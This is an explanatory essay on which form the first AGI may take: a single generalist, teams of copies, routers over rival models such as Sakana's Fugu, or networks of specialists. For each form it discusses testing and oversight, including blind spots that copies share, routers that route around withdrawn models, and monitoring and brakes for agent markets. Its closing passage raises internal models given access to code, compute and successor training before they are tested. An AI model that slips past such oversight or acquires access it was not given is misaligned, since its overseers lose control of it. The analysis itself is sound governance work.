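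Drexler wrote that generality in AI was "a challenge, not a default", and found it hard to imagine one system generalising across all human knowledge. Language models have since come much closer to that than Drexler expected, and the same general model can now prove theorems and answer support messages. But Drexler also pointed out that a narrow service can benefit from broad knowledge, as a translator does from knowledge of some chemistry, history and psychology. Many current products are narrow services of this kind, including Microsoft's diagnostic system, which uses a general model to do one job.

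### Pressure to make tools more general

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) contrasts Drexler's earlier work with the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who worried that the incentive to give specialised tools more general abilities would be too strong to resist. They made this argument in 2014 and 2016, before Drexler's report, but it is the main economic objection to the report. An AI system becomes more useful as it can take on more tasks, and an owner who keeps their system specialised may lose to a competitor who doesn't.

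For example, the owner of an agent that answers questions about refunds would save more if the agent could also issue them. It would then be useful for the agent to check stock, order replacements and complain to suppliers. Each addition is small, but after enough of them the agent is no longer a narrow tool. Cursor moved partly in this direction when it followed its specialised coding model with one also trained on other knowledge work, although its new owner's plans and chips may have influenced that choice.

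Drexler answers that services can be joined behind one interface, so customers get broad abilities without a single broad agent. The disagreement then depends on whether it costs less to broaden one model or to connect several. A single broad model benefits from shared training, shared memory and larger batches. Connecting models adds work at every handover. For example, if four different models need to read a 20,000-token file, each must process it separately. Connecting them is still worthwhile when one model is much cheaper or better at part of the job.

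Either approach could produce an agent rather than a tool. Everitt and colleagues note that a system of specialised tools could behave like an agent even if none of its parts did. Drexler acknowledges this risk, and also thinks people may build agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

### Rare tasks

To count as AGI, a system must handle rare tasks as well as common ones. If developers build specialised models only when they can break even, those models will leave out the rare tasks.

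An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap could be. Suppose there are a million kinds of task. Over a specialist's useful life, the most common kind uses a trillion tokens, the second most common uses half as many, the third uses a third as many, and so on. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern. Suppose also that a specialist saves $4.50 per million tokens compared with a general model.

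| Cost to build one specialist | Break-even volume (tokens) | Kinds of task worth a specialist | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | 10 billion | 100 | 36% |
| $4,500 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 52% |
| $450 | 100 million | 10,000 | 68% |
| $45 | 10 million | 100,000 | 84% |
| $4.50 | 1 million | 1,000,000 | 100% |

Each time the cost of building a specialist falls by 90%, specialists take over another 16% of the work, but the network needs ten times as many of them. At $45,000 each, specialists would do more than a third of the work while covering only one in 10,000 kinds of task. If general models became cheaper and the saving from using a specialist fell to 45 cents, a $45,000 specialist would be worth building only for the ten most common kinds of task, which make up 20% of the work.

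Companies would probably send everything else to a general model. The network might then be able to do anything, but most of its breadth would come from that one model.

Specialised models could fill the gaps if they became almost free to make. Training an adapter can already cost very little, but someone still has to collect examples and check the results. An AI system that did all this for any task for a few dollars would need to understand nearly every task well enough to teach it. Drexler accepts this, and titles one section "General intelligence is equivalent to general capability development". In a network of specialised models, the service that makes them would be the general part.

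A network could also handle rare tasks by combining common skills, as the four agents do with the financial report. A hundred specialists could form 10 billion different five-step sequences, and some would solve problems that nobody had planned for. But the orchestrator would have to find the right sequence. In Meta's tool-use tests, small models planned less well in unfamiliar fields, which suggests that a good orchestrator needs broad knowledge of its own.

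### Sakana's team of general models

Sakana AI released a working network of models in June 2026. Its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two orchestrators, Fugu and Fugu-Ultra, which pass work to a pool of models that includes the generalists Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each orchestrator looks like a single model to the customer.

Fugu is a language model that sends each request to one model in a pool. An added layer scores every model in the pool, and Fugu uses those scores to choose one. It doesn't generate any text to make this choice, so the delay is short.

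To train Fugu, Sakana AI ran every worker several times on questions with known answers and averaged each worker's marks. It then used the temperature formula from distillation to turn the averages into target probabilities for Fugu to assign to the workers. With marks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 and a temperature of 0.2 (invented values), the targets are 61%, 37% and 2%. Fugu therefore learns that the second worker is nearly as good as the first, which it would not learn if it were trained only on which worker was best. In a later stage, Sakana AI made many slightly altered versions of Fugu, tried them on whole coding jobs and blended the most successful into the next version.

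Fugu-Ultra writes a plan with up to five steps. For each step it chooses a worker, writes the instructions and lists which earlier results the worker may see. Sakana AI hides the other results because workers otherwise tend to follow the first one's approach. In training, a plan scored 0 if software couldn't read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to a right answer.

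The table shows some of the results as percentages. The second column gives the highest score that any of the three models achieved alone.

| Test | Best single model | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Bench Pro (software repair) | 69.2, Claude | 59.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 78.2, GPT | 80.2 | 82.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.3, Gemini | 95.5 | 95.5 |
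| Humanity's Last Exam (many subjects) | 49.8, Claude | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 94.8, GPT | 86.6 | 93.6 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 72.8 | 71.9 | 74.4 |

GPT-5.5, the best of the three, averaged 70.5 on the 11 tests. Using the best model for each test would raise that to 72.8, so more than half of Fugu-Ultra's advantage could come from a simple list of which model is best at what. Combining models seems to add the remaining 1.5 points. However, developers reported most of the single models' scores themselves and may have used different software, so small differences mean little.

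Sakana AI also had each system run 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra finished with an average error score of 0.9774, against 0.9781 for the best single model. Each system's results varied by more than that difference over three runs, so Fugu-Ultra's lead could be due to chance.

The orchestrators found differences between the generalists, even within a single job. On Terminal Bench, Fugu used GPT-5.5 for much of the work and switched to Claude at difficult points in debugging. This supports the claim that a group can do better than its members, but not the claim that cheap specialists will form the group, because Fugu-Ultra makes several calls to expensive models to get a better answer.

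Sakana AI's launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, also presents the system as protection against losing a supplier, since Fugu can replace a model that becomes unavailable. It refers to the American export controls that had just removed Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models from the market. Fugu's pool lacked those models for the same reason, and The Decoder expected Fugu to score higher with them.

OpenRouter has since added Fugu to its service, according to Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu*. Customers can now select Fugu as if it were a single model, though it routes requests to several others.

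### Four possible forms

The first AGI could be a single general-purpose model, with its general ability in one set of parameters and some help from tools such as a web browser. One laboratory would train and run it, and so could test it before release. But the test results would depend on the software around the model. In Meta's tests of mathematical proof, the same Gemini model did far better in one program than in another. A laboratory that tested only with the weaker program would underestimate what customers could do with the model.

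A laboratory could also reach AGI with many copies of one generalist working together. Anthropic used about 60 copies of Claude in this way on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. Most of the ability would still be in the shared parameters, but a team can finish work that would take one copy too long. Tomašev and colleagues expect copies to work together well, because they can exchange information quickly and are less likely to have conflicting aims. Copies are also cheap to improve. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, where a developer with N cars can collect experience N times as fast as with one and divide the cost of training among them.

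Testing one copy reveals a good deal about the rest, but not how a thousand behave together. The laboratory could test large teams before release, though customers might later build larger ones. Copies are also likely to share blind spots. If three checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 0.1% of errors will get past all three, but three copies that overlook the same errors will still miss 10%.

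Systems like Fugu suggest another form for the first AGI, in which a router connects a few rival generalists. Most of the ability would be in the generalists, and each would remain broad without the router. Several companies would share control, with the laboratories running the models and another company choosing among them, sometimes using a supplier's technology. For example, 潘 reports that a startup called Not Diamond provides the technology behind OpenRouter's automatic router.

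Sakana AI could test Fugu-Ultra before releasing it, but the results apply only while the worker models stay the same. Five steps can be assigned to three workers in 243 ways, and varying the instructions adds more combinations. A laboratory that found a problem could withdraw its own model, but a router built to work around missing suppliers would keep using the other suppliers' models.

A network of specialists under an orchestrator would get its ability from the parts working together, with much of it coming from the orchestrator. One company might run the whole network, or agents belonging to thousands of owners might trade services with nobody in charge. Drexler thinks separate parts make AI safer, because engineers can test each one in different settings and have independent systems check one another's work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulators may find it easier to control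 transactions between agents than the inner workings of one large model.

Testing each specialist separately can't rule out surprises when they work together, though. A hundred specialists can form 3.9 million groups of four. A company that owned all of them could at least test the complete system before release, but an open network has no release date, so there is no equivalent point at which to test it.

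Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose continuous monitoring. Overseers would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They would also look for a stable cluster of agents that exchange a lot of information, since this could be the core of a general system. The researchers recommend keeping markets of agents in a controlled environment, with automatic brakes if activity rises too fast. They acknowledge that such a market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, and that every outside connection gives harm a way to spread.

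### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The market for AI services determines which models process most of the world's tokens, but a laboratory can use a model long before selling it, or without ever selling it. Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm came from an internal research version of Claude, and Google DeepMind's result on class groups came from an internal version of Gemini 4.

A laboratory can also justify spending more on AI than an ordinary customer would. It doesn't pay list price for its own models, although running them uses chips that could otherwise serve customers. A frontier model may be too expensive for processing refunds but still worth using for research on the next model, where a small gain in ability can be worth a great deal.

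Tomašev and colleagues argued partly from the limits of single agents, noting that most models could not manage software tasks longer than about three hours. That part of their case looks weaker now that Claude has coordinated a team of its own copies for a day and a half on the problem related to the Riemann hypothesis.

A laboratory can also combine its internal model, which an outside network can't use, with any specialist on the market. Some specialists, such as Intercom's customer service model, and some data are private, so a laboratory can't copy everything. Even so, the first AGI seems more likely to be a generalist, or a team of its copies, inside a laboratory than a network of specialists that developed in the market.

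The market still affects who builds the first AGI. Revenue from customers helps pay for chips, so a laboratory that loses its customers to cheap open-weight models may not be able to afford to train its next large model. If laboratories stopped releasing their best models, developers who rely on distillation would have weaker models to distil from, and other companies would have more reason to combine the models they could still get, as Sakana AI did.

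If a laboratory used an AGI internally before releasing it, tests before public release could come too late. Staff might already have given it access to code, computing power and the training of its successor, so the laboratory would have to test it before they started using it.
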